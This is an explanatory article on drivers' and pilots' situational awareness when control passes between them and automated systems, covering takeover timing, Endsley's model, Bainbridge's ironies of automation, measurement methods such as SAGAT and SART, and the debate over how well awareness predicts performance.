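# Situational awareness in handovers between people and automated systems

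## What a handover is and what awareness it needs

Situational awareness, which many researchers call "situation awareness", is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. It matters when people and automated systems hand a task to each other, because whichever receives the task needs a picture of the situation the other has been handling. Drivers, pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers all face this problem, and most of the research concerns drivers and pilots.

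A driver on a motorway has switched on a system that steers, brakes and accelerates, and she is now reading a book. A few hundred metres ahead, road workers have closed her lane. The car's sensors detect the cones, but the system cannot deal with the closure, so the car sounds a chime and displays a request for her to drive. She puts the book down, looks up, finds the cones, checks her mirror and steers into the next lane.

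The transfer of the driving task from the car to the driver is a handover, as was the transfer from her to the car when she switched the system on. Her resumption of the task is a takeover, and the chime and message together are a takeover request. Her takeover time runs from the request to her first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the system can no longer cope. If the car is doing 120 km/h and the request comes 300 metres before the cones, the budget is nine seconds; at 80 km/h it would be thirteen and a half. If the designers expect her to need three of the nine seconds, the remaining six are the takeover buffer.

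While she was reading, she was out of the loop, meaning she was neither controlling the car nor following what it did closely enough to step in. Her car also had a high degree of automation. This term describes how much of a task the automation does, from gathering information to acting on it, and with how much authority.

Whether she may read depends on the car. Engineers usually classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International (2021), a standards body, and two of its levels matter most for handovers. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times and step in whenever necessary, with or without a warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself, but only under a limited set of conditions. The driver may look away, but the SAE table of duties reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's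 *Level of Driving Automation* requires the driver to remain receptive to a request to intervene and respond to it in a timely manner.

So the driver reading a book is within the rules at Level 3 but is misusing the car at Level 2. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input, requires the car's own screens to stop showing films or other distractions as soon as a takeover request begins, but the car cannot remove a distraction such as a printed book.

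### Perception, comprehension, projection

In the late 1980s, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley formulated the most widely used definition of situational awareness. It has three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation.

Perception is noticing the relevant parts of a situation and the state they are in. The driver sees the cones, a van in her mirror and her own speed. A pilot approaching a runway reads the aircraft's altitude, its rate of descent and the distance still to fly.

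Comprehension is working out what those elements mean together, given what the person is trying to do. For the driver, the cones mean her lane is about to end, and the van means the obvious way out is blocked for now. The pilot compares altitude with distance and realises that the aircraft is too low for this stage of the approach.

Projection is working out what the elements will do next. The driver judges that the van will pass her before she reaches the cones. The pilot sees that, at the current rate of descent, the aircraft will hit the ground short of the runway.

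The higher levels depend on the lower ones, but good perception does not guarantee comprehension or projection. A novice may notice everything an expert notices and still not understand what it means. Projection also requires information gathered over time. A driver can see where the van is from one glance in the mirror, but needs a longer look, or a second one, to tell how fast it is gaining. A person who has just looked up from a book lacks that information, however good their eyesight, so awareness takes time to build.

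Awareness is also separate from the decision that follows it. A driver who has not noticed the lorry close behind her may brake hard for the cones. That would be a sensible choice on an empty road, so her mistake is in her awareness of the traffic rather than in how she chose to respond. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, borrows a shorter definition that distinguishes awareness from the decision and shows why the two belong together: "knowing what is going on so you can figure out what to do".

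### Knowing about the automation

Someone who takes over from a machine has to know about the machine as well as the road or the sky, starting with its mode. A car may be controlling its speed, its steering or both. An autopilot may be holding an altitude or climbing to a new one. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in, what it controls and what it will do next. A driver who thinks the car is steering when it is only holding its speed can let it drift out of its lane even with her eyes on the road. Acting on a mistaken belief about the mode is called a mode error.

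The driver also needs to know why the car is handing over. Lu notes that some traffic jam assistants switch off because the driver has kept both hands off the wheel for too long, between 10 and 30 seconds depending on the manufacturer. The road may be clear when this happens. Roadworks require her to look ahead and in the mirror, while a failed sensor may not correspond to anything visible outside the car. If the car uses the same chime for all three, she has to search for the reason, which uses up part of her time budget.

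The driver also needs to know whether she or the system is in control now. She can't tell just from having her hand on the wheel, because under the United Nations regulation a driver can override the system, meaning that her input takes priority, while the system is still active. If she then relaxes her grip, she needs to know whether the car will keep steering. In a cockpit, two pilots have to agree on who or what is in control. Lu also mentions the case in which neither the driver nor the automation is performing a control task, which can easily happen if the driver believes that the car is still performing it.

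### Kinds of handover

Handovers differ in direction, in who starts them and in how much notice they give. Lu's thesis classifies them most carefully by direction and initiator, starting from what the car and driver are doing at a given moment. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed and monitoring the road. Alpha, a number from 0 to 1, represents the driver's monitoring. At 0 the driver takes in nothing, as when asleep, and at 1 the driver is fully aware of what is going on.

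Lu builds six driving states from these parts. In State 1, the driver does everything. The car controls speed in State 2.1 and steering in State 2.2. In States 3, 4 and 5, the car controls both, and the driver watches constantly in State 3, some of the time in State 4 and not at all in State 5. When the driver with the book takes over, the state changes from State 5 to State 1.

A driver can move from State 3 to State 5 without touching a control, and the dashboard display will look the same. Lu calls this a monitoring transition, as opposed to a control transition, in which control of steering or speed passes between the driver and the car. The SAE levels do not show monitoring transitions because they specify what the driver should be doing. Lu's states describe what the driver is actually doing, so somebody reading in a Level 2 car is in State 5, whatever the owner's manual requires.

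Alpha is a crude measure, however, because it combines perception, comprehension and projection into one number. It therefore cannot represent a driver who has seen the cones but not yet understood what they mean.

For control transitions, Lu asks who starts the handover, who has control afterwards and whether the handover has to happen. The answers give six types:

| Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | Does it have to happen? | Example |
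|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | No | The driver switches off cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | Yes | The driver notices that the automation has failed without warning |
| Driver | Automation | No | The driver switches cruise control on |
| Driver | Automation | Yes | The driver feels a heart attack coming on and gives the car control |
| Automation | Driver | Yes | The car asks the driver to take over before roadworks |
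| Automation | Automation | Yes | The car brakes because the driver has not reacted to a vehicle ahead |

There is no optional handover that the automation starts, because software follows rules and has no preferences to act on.

Lu expects a handover to be more dangerous when one party starts it and the other ends up with the task, since the receiver may not be ready. The party giving up control then has to prepare the other and make sure that it can drive. That seems right for takeover requests. Lu adds that a party who starts a handover and takes control itself is usually prepared. This is harder to accept for a driver who grabs the wheel after spotting a failure, since she may have had only a second's notice.

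Lu deliberately left notice out of the classification because what counts as urgent depends on speed, visibility, the road and the driver, and Lu saw no clear way to separate urgent handovers from the rest. The United Nations regulation distinguishes more simply between planned and unplanned events. A planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, can be known in advance, for instance when the driver switches the system on. An unplanned event is unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point, such as road construction, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The amount of warning varies among unplanned events, since a car might detect roadworks from a long way off but a falling load gives little notice.

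Planned and unplanned events both lead to a takeover request, but in a silent failure the automation reaches a limit or breaks down without detecting it, so it gives no signal. The driver has to discover the problem and start the handover herself. She needs prior awareness most in this case, because nothing prompts her to acquire it.

### The timeline of a takeover

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) sets out the order of events in a takeover that does begin with a request. The car is driving itself when it meets a system limit, a situation outside the conditions it was designed for. In the example, the limit is the closed lane, which the car detects from some way off. The car issues the takeover request and may begin to slow down. The driver breaks off what she is doing, turns her attention to the road and makes her first deliberate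 input. She then has to stabilise the car and complete the manoeuvre, ideally before the time budget runs out.

Researchers define the third of these moments, the start of manual driving, in two ways. An international standard, ISO 21959, defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers take that start to be the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel or a finger on a button, while others take it to be the first conscious steering or braking. Liang and colleagues choose conscious input, partly because moving the hands to the wheel looks like a reflex and takes about the same time in different traffic situations. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal travels more than 10% of its range.

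Even this threshold is based only on movement of the wheel and the pedal. A driver can turn the wheel by 3 degrees before she has looked in the mirror, so a short takeover time is not evidence that she knows what is around her.

The relation between the intervals is simple:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues use "buffer" to mean a margin that designers choose before the request goes out. It is easy to confuse with the time left over once the driver has responded, which researchers calculate the same way but measure afterwards. Designers have to base the buffer on a predicted takeover time, so a driver who is slower than predicted uses up some of it. The buffer also has to cover the time the driver needs to stabilise the car, and there is no accepted threshold comparable to the 2 degrees and the 10% for when this is complete.

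Some drivers will not respond at all. Lu's classification does not include them because it covers only completed handovers. The United Nations regulation requires the car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to resume control in time. This is an automatic procedure for reducing the danger, and it may end with the car stopped.

### Bainbridge's argument

The reasons to expect trouble at handovers predate automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the person with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have provided little support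 for them. Typically the person has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with few, well-timed actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An operator out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's last action. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after a period in which their skill has faded.

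Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

The argument about current knowledge is the most relevant to situational awareness. An operator in control has in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions as well as the readings. These include what the process has been doing, what they expect it to do and what they intend to do next. This knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once from an automatic controller doesn't have this time and can act only on minimal information.

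Bainbridge argues that watching the automation all day does not solve this problem, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

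*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by a handful of studies. It concerns trained professionals, and not all of it applies to motorists. The driver with the book may have driven herself to work that morning, so her skills need not have faded. But she lacks knowledge of the current situation and has only seconds to acquire it, whereas the plant operator took a quarter of an hour or more.

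Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a process fails. If it can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down by hand. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures in between, well-drilled manual responses can give the operator more time, provided that the operator practises them often on a realistic simulator. A handover nine seconds before a closed lane probably falls in this middle range, but very few car owners have a simulator to practise on.

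## How awareness is measured around a handover

Because a simulator's log shows when a driver turned the wheel but not what she knew at the time, researchers either ask her or infer it from something they can record, such as her gaze, brain activity or driving. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. Researchers had used 26 of them with healthcare staff, nine with pilots and only six with drivers. Some of the most respected tools are poorly suited to motorway handovers, which may take less than ten seconds, whereas operations and flights last for minutes or hours.

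### Freezing the simulation

The most thoroughly tested tool is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers work out what a person doing the task needs to know and write questions to match. During the experiment, they stop the simulator without warning and blank the screens. The participant then answers the questions from memory, such as how fast the car was going, why the lane is closing and where the van will be in five seconds. The researchers restart the simulation, and afterwards they mark each answer against what was true in the simulation when it stopped and calculate the percentage correct.

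*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarizes the usual advice on procedure. Researchers should ask 10 to 15 questions per freeze and keep each freeze under two minutes. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a run. There should be at least two or three in all, at random moments three to six minutes apart, so that people can't predict a freeze and prepare for it.

Handover studies break most of these rules. Researchers want to measure awareness around the takeover request, so they can't time the freeze at random, and after a run or two participants learn to expect questions when they hear a chime. A nine-second time budget has room for only one freeze. To study how awareness grows from second to second, researchers have to stop different runs at different points and combine the results into a curve, which does not show how awareness grew in any single run.

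The questions can also act as cues, as Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in the 1990s. A driver who has just answered a question about a van will probably look for a van when the road reappears. This makes it hard to measure awareness and the takeover in the same run. In *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023) had 32 drivers read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes while a simulated car drove itself. A takeover request then came with a countdown. Shortly before the countdown ended, the researchers froze the simulation and asked 21 questions, allowing up to six minutes for the answers. The drivers then had to deal with the roadworks or accident ahead. The researchers cited earlier advice from Endsley that a break of this length does not harm performance, but it still gave drivers several minutes to think about the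 road just before they had to take over.

### What an average score hides

In the closed-lane example, two drivers are tested separately in the simulator. Each looks up from a book as the takeover request sounds, and the researchers freeze the simulation at that moment. The car is travelling at 120 km/h, and the cones are 300 metres ahead. A van in the next lane is 40 metres behind and travelling at 140 km/h, so it will draw level in about seven seconds, two seconds before the car reaches the cones. The drivers' answers below are invented.

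| Level | Question | Correct answer | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is behind you in the next lane? | A van | A van (right) | A van (right) |
| Perception | How fast is your car going? | 120 km/h | 120 km/h (right) | 90 km/h (wrong) |
| Comprehension | What do the cones mean? | Your lane is closed | My lane is closed (right) | The hard shoulder is closed (wrong) |
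| Comprehension | Could you change lanes now without making anyone brake? | No | Yes (wrong) | No (right) |
| Projection | Where will the van be when you reach the cones? | Just ahead of you | Well behind me (wrong) | Just ahead of me (right) |
| Projection | How long until you reach the cones? | 9 seconds | 20 seconds (wrong) | 12 seconds (wrong) |

Both drivers score three out of six, but Driver A is about to pull out in front of the van. Driver B will let the van pass and then keep driving towards the cones.

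Scoring each level separately helps explain Driver A, whose scores of 100% for perception, 50% for comprehension and 0% for projection describe someone who has seen everything but not yet worked out what it will do. Driver B scores 50% at every level, so the separate scores don't help. Driver B's answers make sense only when sorted by subject, because those about the van are all right and those about the car's own speed and the cones are all wrong. The two numerical errors amount to one, since a car doing 90 km/h would take 12 seconds to cover 300 metres. With two questions per level, a score can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a driver who guesses at two yes-or-no questions has a 75% chance of getting at least one right.

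In a study by Schwindt and colleagues, drivers scored an average of 45.8% on awareness questions in a roadworks scenario. Most drivers got the navigation questions wrong, such as the distance to the next exit, and this lowered the average. But a driver with seconds to avoid a row of cones has no reason to know where the next exit is. The researchers had anticipated this problem and asked 78 people online to rate how much each piece of information mattered for a safe takeover. Weighting the answers by these ratings raised the average to 55.8%.

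Neither total, weighted or unweighted, correlated with how well the drivers took over. Some individual answers did. Drivers who knew there was a vehicle behind them took over earlier, while those who knew which lanes were closed took over later. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that late drivers may have used the extra time to look around. That is plausible, but the correlations are unreliable. The researchers report seven significant results, whereas chance alone would give about 17 if they tested 21 questions against all eight of their performance measures in both scenarios.

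### Questions while the task continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness without freezing the task, and the displays stay visible. The participant gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when ready. Researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. They treat a quick, correct answer as a sign of good awareness, reasoning that a person who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look for it.

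Asking questions during the task suits an air traffic controller with a quiet moment every minute or so, but a driver in the middle of a takeover has no such moment. If she waits to answer until she has changed lanes, her answer describes her awareness after the danger has passed. If she answers at once, three seconds of thought use up a third of her time budget. A question about traffic behind her may also prompt her to check the mirror, which would create some of the awareness the researchers meant to measure.

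Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM and similar methods across 243 studies. A method's sensitivity was the share of studies in which it detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between a good display and a poor one. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions asked in real time. SPAM interfered with performance or workload in six of the 15 studies that measured this, and SAGAT in none of 11. The two methods predicted performance equally well.

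The 94% comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's. The independence of the evidence is also in question, because Endsley invented SAGAT and *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that the evidence for its validity came mainly from Endsley's own reviews, although many other researchers ran the underlying studies. The meta-review still recommends SAGAT as the best tool available. Applying the 94% to handovers would be a mistake, though, because a study that freezes the simulation once, at a moment the driver can predict, is not using SAGAT as intended.

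### Self-ratings

With SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, participants rate themselves after the run is over. In the short version they give three ratings: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was happening. The score is:

awareness = understanding + (supply − demand)

If a driver rates her understanding at 5, her supply of attention at 5 and the demand on it at 3, her SART score is 7. If heavier traffic then raises the demand to 6, her score falls to 4, even though she understands just as much and has just as much attention to give. As this would suggest, SART scores correlate with ratings of workload, and most studies comparing them with SAGAT or SPAM have found no significant relationship.

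A more basic difficulty is that people can't rate what they missed. A driver who never saw the van may honestly report an excellent grasp of the traffic. Ratings also depend on the outcome, since a driver who got safely past the cones will tend to think she knew what she was doing. Because SART covers the whole episode, it can't separate what she knew when the chime sounded from what she knew four seconds later.

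Self-ratings most likely measure confidence, which matters at a handover because a driver who wrongly believes she knows everything about the traffic around her has no reason to check the mirror again. Researchers could learn more by comparing drivers' confidence with their SAGAT answers than from either measure alone.

Trained observers can also rate awareness, and hospitals often use them to assess teams. Raters agree less about awareness than about more visible skills such as communication, and they have very little to rate when a lone driver says nothing for nine seconds.

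### Eyes, heart and brain

An eye tracker records where a person is looking, sometimes 200 times a second. Software divides the record into fixations, when the eyes rest on something, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Researchers mark out areas such as the road, the mirrors and the dashboard, and calculate how soon, how often and for how long the driver looked at each. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the driver, and it samples often enough to follow a takeover from beginning to end.

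Gaze is at best evidence of perception. A driver may look at a van without registering it, and even if she does register it, a gaze recording cannot show whether she expects it to pass. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that combined a physiological measure with a direct measure of awareness. They found that awareness correlated with aspects of eye movement that people consciously control, such as how long they look at something, but not consistently. Ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four of those found a significant correlation with any eye measure. Pupil size is also hard to interpret at a handover, because pupils respond to light and the driver may be looking up from a dim page to a bright road.

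An experiment from August 2026 shows how easily a score based on eye measurements can be called awareness. For *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' eyes during the five seconds before a takeover request, while the drivers watched videos or read news and sent messages. They combined pupil area, saccade duration and fixation duration into one score, giving more weight to measures that varied widely and overlapped little with the others. A machine-learning model used the score and other information to sort takeover reactions by speed with 81.8% accuracy.

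The 81.8% accuracy comes from a small test. Only 27 of the 42 drivers gave usable data, for a total of 108 takeovers, and the researchers held back a fifth of these for the final test, so the figure corresponds to 18 correct out of 22. They also never asked the drivers what they knew, so the score may reflect awareness, how absorbing the video was, or how quickly a particular driver's eyes tend to move. Wan and colleagues call it a proxy. It might still help a car predict whether its driver is ready, because such a prediction can work without anyone knowing why.

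Heart rate is the measure least suited to handovers. Results across studies are mixed, and heart rate does not have time to settle at a new level in short tasks.

Brain measures are more promising, though there are few studies. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to track oxygen in the blood, which changes several seconds after the brain activity that causes it. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested both against SAGAT. Participants did several tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and in another condition only monitored while automation did the work. The study analysed EEG data from 29 people and fNIRS data from 24.

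An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, task difficulty and performance. The fNIRS signal predicted performance but had no relationship with awareness. EEG could also distinguish working from monitoring with 76% accuracy. People who were only monitoring scored about half as high on SAGAT as people doing the tasks.

Festa and colleagues' EEG study compared steady conditions and did not follow anyone through the change from monitoring to acting that happens in a handover. An engagement index also measures only how engaged drivers are, not what they have understood. It might show that Driver A and Driver B were equally alert, but not that one had misjudged the van and the other the cones.

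### Inferring awareness from performance

The easiest method is to measure the driving rather than awareness itself. Simulators already record takeover time, collisions, the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the smallest time to collision, which is how long the car would have taken to hit the obstacle if nothing had changed. Researchers who use this method take good results to mean that the driver was aware.

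Different measures of awareness can give conflicting results. In the Darmstadt experiment by Schwindt and colleagues, drivers who took over sooner also tended to brake harder, with correlations of about 0.45 in the accident scenario and 0.50 at the roadworks. These drivers would seem more aware than the others if judged by speed, but less aware if judged by smoothness.

A driver can also respond correctly without understanding the situation. Someone who brakes at every alarm will seem aware whenever braking is correct. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, designed their scenarios to address this problem. Fifteen drivers typed text messages with their heads outside a viewing console, so they could not see the road, until an alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. In half of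 the scenarios the pedestrian stepped in front of the car. In the other half the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, and the drivers knew they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily. Braking only when the pedestrian steps out is much better evidence of awareness than a fast reaction in either case. The researchers also gave the drivers questionnaires after each scenario, and they note that a good response can come from compensating behaviour as well as from an accurate picture of the situation.

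### Do awareness scores predict performance?

People with higher awareness scores perform better, which fits most researchers' assumption that awareness is important. However, researchers disagree about the size of the effect.

Endsley's meta-analysis found average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how Endsley arrived at these averages. Their critique is dated earlier than Endsley's article because the article appeared online before it was printed.

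Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. The justification was that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance, so one should look for the pairs that are related. This has some merit, since knowing the next exit isn't expected to improve braking. But Endsley used the correlations themselves to decide which pairs were relevant, which guarantees a high average. The typical study had 24 participants. At that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, so anything smaller was excluded from the average.

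The same problem affects Endsley's predictiveness score, which gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues worked out what this means for a typical paper. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. With three correlations in the paper, the chance that at least one is significant is:

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

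About four in five papers would get full marks for a fairly modest relationship, and testing more pairs could alone raise a paper's chances of getting them.

When Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 reported correlations, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned 139 further results without giving the figures, typically because the results were not significant.

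Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then carried out a full meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so differences in awareness scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual effects could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, a meta-analysis of 265 effects from 87 studies, also describes the association with task performance as moderate, which by convention means a correlation of around 0.3.

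Bakdash therefore makes the stronger case about the average correlation, but its implications for handovers are less clear. The range from −0.15 to 0.60 suggests that awareness matters a great deal in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and we can't tell from the average which kind a takeover is. Endsley's point about relevance still holds if researchers decide what is relevant before looking at the results. Schwindt and colleagues did this with their online ratings and still found no correlation. But with 32 drivers, a true correlation of 0.29 would be significant only a little more than a third of the time, so their result is weak evidence either way.

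### Awareness and spare capacity

Knowing about the van and the cones may not help a driver who has no attention left to act on it. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to separate awareness from spare capacity in a simulator at Delft. They defined spare capacity as the driver's capability minus the demands of the task.

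Fifty-seven drivers each took over control of an automated car nine times, with zero, ten or twenty other vehicles per kilometre and a memory task at three levels of difficulty. The task was to watch a blue box change position and press a button when it returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. The takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead. After each takeover, the drivers rated their awareness using questions adapted from SART, and also rated their own capability and the demands of the task. The researchers supplemented both sets of ratings with gaze measures.

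This gave 466 usable takeovers. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each aspect of performance from the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added awareness or spare capacity to the model's inputs and measured how much the prediction error fell.

| Predicted measure | Fall in error with awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
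|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |
| Driver's satisfaction with the takeover | 16.3% | 37.1% |

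Awareness helped to predict the first, almost reflexive reactions. Spare capacity was a better predictor of takeover time and of how smoothly the driver handled the car, and adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity did not improve it significantly. Neither helped to predict the smallest time to collision. The best model of takeover time still had a typical error of about 1.1 seconds, which is large for a time budget of seven seconds.

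These measures do not separate spare capacity from awareness well enough to show that spare capacity matters more once a driver starts to act. SART already includes attention supplied minus attention demanded, which is close to capability minus demand, so the two predictors overlap by design. Drivers also gave both sets of ratings after the takeover, when someone who had just swerved might well rate her capability as low. The 37.1% for satisfaction largely reflects that people who think they are capable are pleased with how they did.

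Liang and colleagues treated long and frequent looks at the side mirrors as signs of low spare capacity, and the drivers who looked most took longer to take over. But drivers also check the mirrors to find out about the van, so some of those looks may have come from drivers building awareness rather than lacking capacity.

### The circularity objection

A deeper criticism is that situational awareness may explain nothing. In 1995, John Flach described the reasoning as circular. We conclude that operators lost situational awareness because they did the wrong thing, then say they did the wrong thing because they lost situational awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel developed the criticism in 2004, arguing that terms of this kind rename a failure without describing its mechanism, and that no evidence could prove them wrong. For example, if we judge a driver's awareness only by whether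 she hits the cones, no result could count against the claim that lost awareness made her hit them.

Dekker later warned that investigators can use "lost situational awareness" to blame people after an accident. Almost anyone who crashes has, in hindsight, failed to notice or understand something.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it separately. For example, researchers can compare a driver's beliefs about a van's position and speed with its actual position and speed, whatever the driver does next. A driver may know exactly what is happening and still choose badly, or know very little and still avoid a bad outcome.

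The reply to the charge of circularity works for SAGAT. Driver A's answers are wrong because the van is 40 metres behind and gaining, and they would be just as wrong if Driver A then braked and avoided it. The claim that awareness improves performance can also fail, since the correlation could have been zero, and at 0.26 it is weaker than many theories of awareness would suggest. However, averaging only the significant correlations makes the argument circular again, because the results are then selected for supporting the hypothesis.

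A researcher who infers poor awareness from a slow takeover can't then use poor awareness to explain the slow takeover, because the researcher hasn't compared what the driver knew with the facts of the situation. Ratings that drivers give after the event are only partly better, since the drivers already know how it ended. Wan and colleagues' score is independent of the takeover because it is based on eye movements recorded beforehand. But nobody has compared the score with what the drivers knew, so the finding links certain eye movements to certain reaction times without showing that the score measures awareness.

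Scenarios like the ones with the pedestrian fall in between. A driver who consistently brakes only when the pedestrian steps out has almost certainly noticed the pedestrian. Accident investigators can seldom compare a driver's responses in this way, because a crash happens only once. Without a record of where the driver was looking or her own account of what she saw, they can tell that she did not steer away from the cones but not whether she knew they were there.

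## How awareness declines while automation does the work

A driver who has let the car drive itself for an hour might miss a closed lane because her attention has faded, or because the car has never failed her. She might also have watched the road without having to think about it, lost a cue that the automation removed, or been reading. Researchers group all of these under the out-of-the-loop performance problem, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a better display won't help a driver who is looking at a book, and telling drivers to watch the road won't help those who already are.

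### Five causes and what each predicts

Falling vigilance is the decline in attention during a long watch over something that rarely changes. Bainbridge put the limit of effective attention under these conditions at about half an hour. Monitoring is also harder than it looks. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, cite experiments in which people who had to keep monitoring grew tired and rated their workload as high.

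Over-reliance depends more on how reliable the automation has been than on how long someone has been monitoring it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, call it complacency and say that it usually arises with highly reliable automation. One of their examples is an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats on the wings correctly, and the warning system they relied on to alert them did not work. Checking something less often when it almost never fails is fairly sensible and tends to look negligent only after a failure, although the word "complacency" makes it sound like a character flaw.

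Passive processing can affect even someone who is alert and suspicious of the automation. A driver deciding when to change lanes must work out what the van behind her is doing. If the car decides, she can look at the van for just as long without working that out. Similarly, psychologists have found in memory experiments that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read.

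Automation can also remove or change the feedback a person used to get. A driver holding the wheel feels a crosswind pushing the car sideways, but if the car is steering, she may feel nothing. Bainbridge had warned that automation could hide a fault in this way, and it happened in the 1980s on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for an engine that was losing power, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

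Displaying the missing information only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to read it. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) gave 45 pilots and 45 students a program that recommended decisions, and varied how the screen showed the program's confidence in each option. People took an average of 10.0 seconds to decide when confidence was shown as "high", "medium" or "low", 14.7 seconds when it was shown as a percentage, and 12.9 seconds when it wasn't shown. None of the formats made them choose the recommended option more often.

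The last cause is that people turn their attention to another task, like the driver who reads a book. That task may be using the automation itself. When Willems and Heiney gave air traffic controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft, the controllers who assisted with planning looked more at the tool and less at the radar display.

The five causes predict different things:

| Cause | When awareness should be lowest | What should restore it |
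|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | Late in a long, uneventful watch, even in someone who distrusts the automation | A break or a change of activity |
| Over-reliance | At the first failure after a long run without one | Experience of the automation failing |
| Passive processing | From early on, with perception intact and comprehension poor | Making the decisions oneself |
| Lost feedback | Whenever the missing cue matters, even in someone alert and partly in control | Getting the cue back |
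| Attention on another task | While the other task lasts, and most of all if it takes the eyes away | Putting the task down and looking |

Outside a laboratory, the causes of declining awareness reinforce each other. A driver picks up her phone in a Level 2 car because it has steered well for months, so over-reliance leads to distraction. A driver who reads a book in a Level 3 car isn't over-relying on the automation, because the rules allow her to read, but her awareness may be just as poor.

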